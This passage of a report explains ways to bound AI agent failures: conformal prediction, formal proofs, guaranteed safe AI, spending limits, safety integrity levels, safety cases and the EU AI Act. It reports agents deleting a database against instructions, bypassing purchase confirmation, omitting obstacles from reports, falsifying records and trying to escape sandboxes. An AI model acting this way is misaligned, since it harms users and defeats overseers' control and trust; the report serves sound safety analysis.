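An agent can also avoid errors by handing over the cases it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear engineers often design systems to enter a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as successful when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person instead of inventing a conclusion.

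Conformal prediction attaches a number to this. The system returns a set of possible answers, built so that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose an agent assigns invoices to accounts, and its owner chooses an α of 10%. The owner takes 19 past invoices and has a bookkeeper look up the right account for each. For every invoice, the agent gives each account a probability, and the owner records an error score of 1 minus the probability given to the right account. The 18th lowest of the 19 scores is 0.85. The set for a new invoice then contains every account to which the agent gives a probability of at least 15%.

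If the agent gives 93% to travel, the set contains only travel, and the agent files the invoice itself. If it gives 70% to travel and 20% to training, the set contains both, and the agent asks the bookkeeper.

The guarantee holds if the new invoice is of the same kind as the old ones, meaning that all 20 could equally well have arrived in any order. The new invoice's error score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right account. This is true however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets and more requests for help.

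The 90% rate applies to all invoices together, and the rate can be lower for the ones the agent files alone. Suppose that out of 100 invoices, 60 get a set with one account, 40 get a set with several, and ten of the sets omit the right account. If all ten are among the 60, the agent correctly files only 50 of the 60 invoices that nobody checks, or about 83%.

Selective prediction measures errors only on the tasks that the agent accepts. If the agent accepts 60% of its tasks, showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% takes 299 accepted tasks without an error, or about 500 tasks in total. Before the test, the evaluator has to set a threshold for how confident the agent must be to accept a task. Someone who tries ten thresholds and keeps whichever passes would need 528 accepted tasks without an error at that threshold to reach the same 95%, because one of the ten might pass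 by luck. Evaluators should report the share of tasks accepted alongside the error rate, since an agent could avoid all errors by declining every task.

Both methods fail when the new cases stop resembling the old ones. If the company buys a competitor, and a fifth of its invoices now come from a business with different accounts, coverage might be 50% on those and still 90% on the rest, or 82% overall. The owner could easily miss the change, because the agent may be just as confident as before. An attacker can do much worse damage by sending only invoices that the agent gets confidently wrong.

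An agent can also change the conditions itself. If it files one invoice wrongly and then uses that entry as a precedent, its later decisions no longer resemble the 19 used to set the threshold. Treating each whole task as a single case avoids this, but is hard to apply to open-ended work such as a market report, because nobody can list all the acceptable versions to decide which belong in the set.

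### Machine-checked proofs and verified code

A proof can cover every possible input, which no finite number of tests can do. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

People who use a proof don't have to trust the agent that produced it, because the proof assistant's kernel checks it. An agent that finds a valid proof in only 5% of independent attempts has a 90% chance of producing at least one in 45 attempts, and the kernel will reject the invalid ones. The success rate affects how many attempts are needed, but not whether an accepted proof is valid, assuming that the kernel has no bugs.

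Programmers can write a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do, and prove that the program satisfies it on every input. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, has such a proof, which assumes that the hardware behaves as described.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification itself can contain errors. Suppose a company asks an agent for a payroll program and specifies that the total paid must equal the total salary budget. A program that pays the whole budget to one employee provably meets that specification. A better specification would require each employee to receive the right salary, less tax, in the account on file. Even then, if a fraudster has changed the account on file, the verified program will pay the fraudster.

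AI systems are getting better at writing formal proofs. In July 2025 Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs checked in Lean. Proving that code is correct seemed to be harder. On *Verina*, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for more than 60% of the tasks but proved it correct at the first attempt for fewer than 5%. This gap suggests that proving code correct is harder than writing it, but the models tested are now old, so it is weaker evidence of what current models can do.

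Formal proof suits tasks that have an exact definition of success, such as sorting records, encrypting a file or calculating tax under fixed rules. It would not help much with the onboarding page, because the manager had not decided what "better" means.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its written output. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof can concern probabilities, so the result could have the same form as a robustness guarantee, namely that the chance of a stated harm is at most ε.

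For a payroll agent, the world model would describe the staff database, the bank's payment system and how messages reach the agent. The specification might allow payments only to accounts that two managers have approved. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of messages could lead to a payment to any other account.

Critics object that the real world is too complicated to describe in this way. The payroll model might leave out a manager who approves requests without reading them, or a bug in the bank's software. Harm is even harder to define for an agent that gives advice or negotiates with people. A proof about an inaccurate model may also make people more confident than they should be.

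Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be useful without being complete. It can be cautious, allowing for a range of outcomes when nobody knows which will occur. The specification can also cover a few serious harms instead of everything people value. AI systems could help write the models, with people checking them, and monitors could switch to a safe fallback if events stop matching the model's predictions.

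How much this reply achieves depends on how often the model is wrong. If m is the chance that a task involves something the model gets wrong, then

real chance of harm ≤ ε + m.

If a proof puts ε at one in a million but the model is wrong for about one task in a thousand, the guarantee is only about one in a thousand, and improving the proof would make almost no difference. Estimating m, the rate at which the model is wrong, probably also requires observing the system at work for a long time, so the limits of testing apply again. The approach is most promising where the system's environment is itself software with written rules, because people can then keep m very small.

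Proving anything about the model itself is also difficult. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact verification method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the internal values a network computes), and that even those networks needed a form of training that limited what they could learn. Language models are far larger. A system can avoid this problem by having an unverified model propose a plan and carrying it out only if a verifier can prove it safe. The verifier then has to analyze the plan but not the network that produced it.

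### Limits from outside the model

A much simpler barrier can sometimes replace the verifier. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted software account. The restrictions should be permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

Two incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite show why an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a limit on what an agent can do. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. If the assistant's password had not allowed deletion, or if the shop's payment page had required a code from the user's phone, the model's behaviour would have mattered much less.

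A spending limit is one guarantee that does not rest on testing alone. If the bank stops an agent from paying out more than $10,000 a day, the agent cannot lose more than that in a day through payments, whatever it does and whoever is attacking it. This holds only if the bank enforces the limit and the agent has no other way to get at the money. The limit has to apply to the daily total, since a limit of $10,000 per payment would still allow a hundred payments. A company running 1,000 copies of the agent also needs a limit on their combined payments, or it could lose $10 million in a day.

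The agent in the earlier example, which had a 90% success rate, earned an average of $90 a task before disasters but lost $910 a task once they were included, because one task in 1,000 caused a $1 million disaster. If a limit reduces the cost of each disaster to $10,000, the average loss from disasters falls from $1,000 to $10 a task, and the agent earns $80 a task overall. The limit doesn't make the agent any better at its job and may make it worse, for instance by blocking some legitimate large payments. If it blocks one in ten of the tasks the agent used to complete, the success rate falls to 81% and the average result to $71 a task, which is still slightly better than the person's $70.

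Making actions reversible also reduces harm. A company can hold payments for a day before sending them, keep deleted files for a month and save the agent's emails as drafts. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If staff notice nine in ten wrong payments before the money leaves, the company loses a tenth of what it would have lost. A delay doesn't help once a trade secret has leaked, because the leak can't be undone.

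Human approval depends on the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on review and see a harmful action about once every five days. After several days without one, the reviewer may well stop reading. If only ten actions a day are irreversible and the reviewer checks only those, the same time allows ten minutes for each.

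The reviewer also needs to see what the agent is about to do, and the agent's own description may not be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. For a payment, the bank's software can show the reviewer the amount and recipient directly. The approval has to come from a person through a channel the agent cannot imitate, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack.

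Technical barriers can also fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely solely on sandboxing, which uses software to isolate a model from other systems. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines on an isolated network. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

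Several barriers protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons, as with two agents that check each other. A monitor adds no protection if whatever breaks the sandbox also disables the monitor. Testing with strong models helps find these shared causes of failure, though a later model may find one that earlier models missed.

### Failure targets in industry

Engineers who build chemical plants and railways have long assumed that a complicated system will sometimes go wrong, so they put separate safety equipment around it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, sets failure targets at four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The middle column of the table gives the bands published by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, for equipment that must act no more than once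 a year. The last column uses the rule from the previous section and assumes independent tests.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean tests to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of that band.

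To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety equipment to the risk they will accept. Suppose a payroll agent would attempt one large unauthorised payment a year, and its owner will accept one such payment in 500 years. The software that blocks these payments may fail at most once in 500 attempts, which is SIL 2. If the agent makes such attempts more than once a year, the standard uses failures per hour instead. One failure in 500 years is about one in 4.4 million hours, which is also SIL 2.

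In this example, the target applies to the blocking software, not the agent. That makes it far easier to meet, because a program that compares an account number with a list is simple enough to test exhaustively or prove correct, and nobody has to know how a language model will react to every email. But the agent's behaviour still matters, because if a new model attempts ten times as many unauthorised payments, the blocker must fail a tenth as often to meet the same target.

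A low measured failure rate is not enough to meet the standard. ABB, an engineering company, explains that engineers must also consider architectural constraints, which cover matters such as backup components, and systematic capability, which is protection against design mistakes. Systematic capability matters most for software. Software does not wear out as a valve does, but a program that mishandles a particular input will do so every time and in every copy.

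With equipment that meets SIL 2, a company could claim that a specific harm stays below a stated rate, but only if the company has identified every way the harm can happen. For example, equipment that blocks bank transfers does not stop an agent from buying gift cards.

### Safety cases

A company that combines several of these methods has to explain why together they make its system acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "safety case" for an organised argument, based on evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Many industries with dangerous equipment already use safety cases.

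A safety case for the payroll agent might start from the claim that it will send less than $10,000 a year to the wrong people. Narrower claims would support this one: the bank enforces the daily limit, staff catch most wrong payments during the one-day delay, and the agent cannot change the list of approved accounts. Each needs its own evidence, such as a contract with the bank, records of past mistakes or a proof about the software. A reader can then see which evidence supports which claim, and what would happen if a claim were false.

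The uncertainties in an argument's claims add up. If the argument needs five claims to be true and the evidence supports each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The argument may also have left out a danger. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, a reliability case, which lists the changes that should trigger new tests, such as a new model.

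In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety and law, describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI (the most advanced models) as "nascent". They want to rethink the foundations of these safety cases using experience from the industries that developed the method.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the proposal does not require this. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" and admits that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match.

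The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, explains that developers should check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The programs that grade a model should not see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of each agent's actions, which would prevent the kind of falsification investigators found after the Hugging Face incident.

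The review arrangements are more unusual. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a second staff member would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered weakness that might invalidate the case would trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

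A dissenting report is a good way to address the main weakness of safety cases, which is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead. But the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that would bear the cost of stopping. Most of the guidelines also describe good practices, such as reviewing datasets, rather than set limits on how often a specific failure may happen. They cover only reinforcement learning, so an employer could not use them as evidence that the finished agent is safe to put in charge of payroll.

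By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a broader proposal, reported on 1 December, that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards when its models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce this or what role governments might have. It suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare across companies.

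### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The system's instructions must include its accuracy level and the metric used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interactions with people and other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article also calls for protection against deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model fail.

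These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Many office agents will fall outside these categories. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, whereas one that only files invoices probably would not, even though it could lose a company a lot of money. Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate for the systems it does cover. A provider that declares 95% accuracy and another that declares 99% could both comply, if each level is appropriate to its system's purpose.
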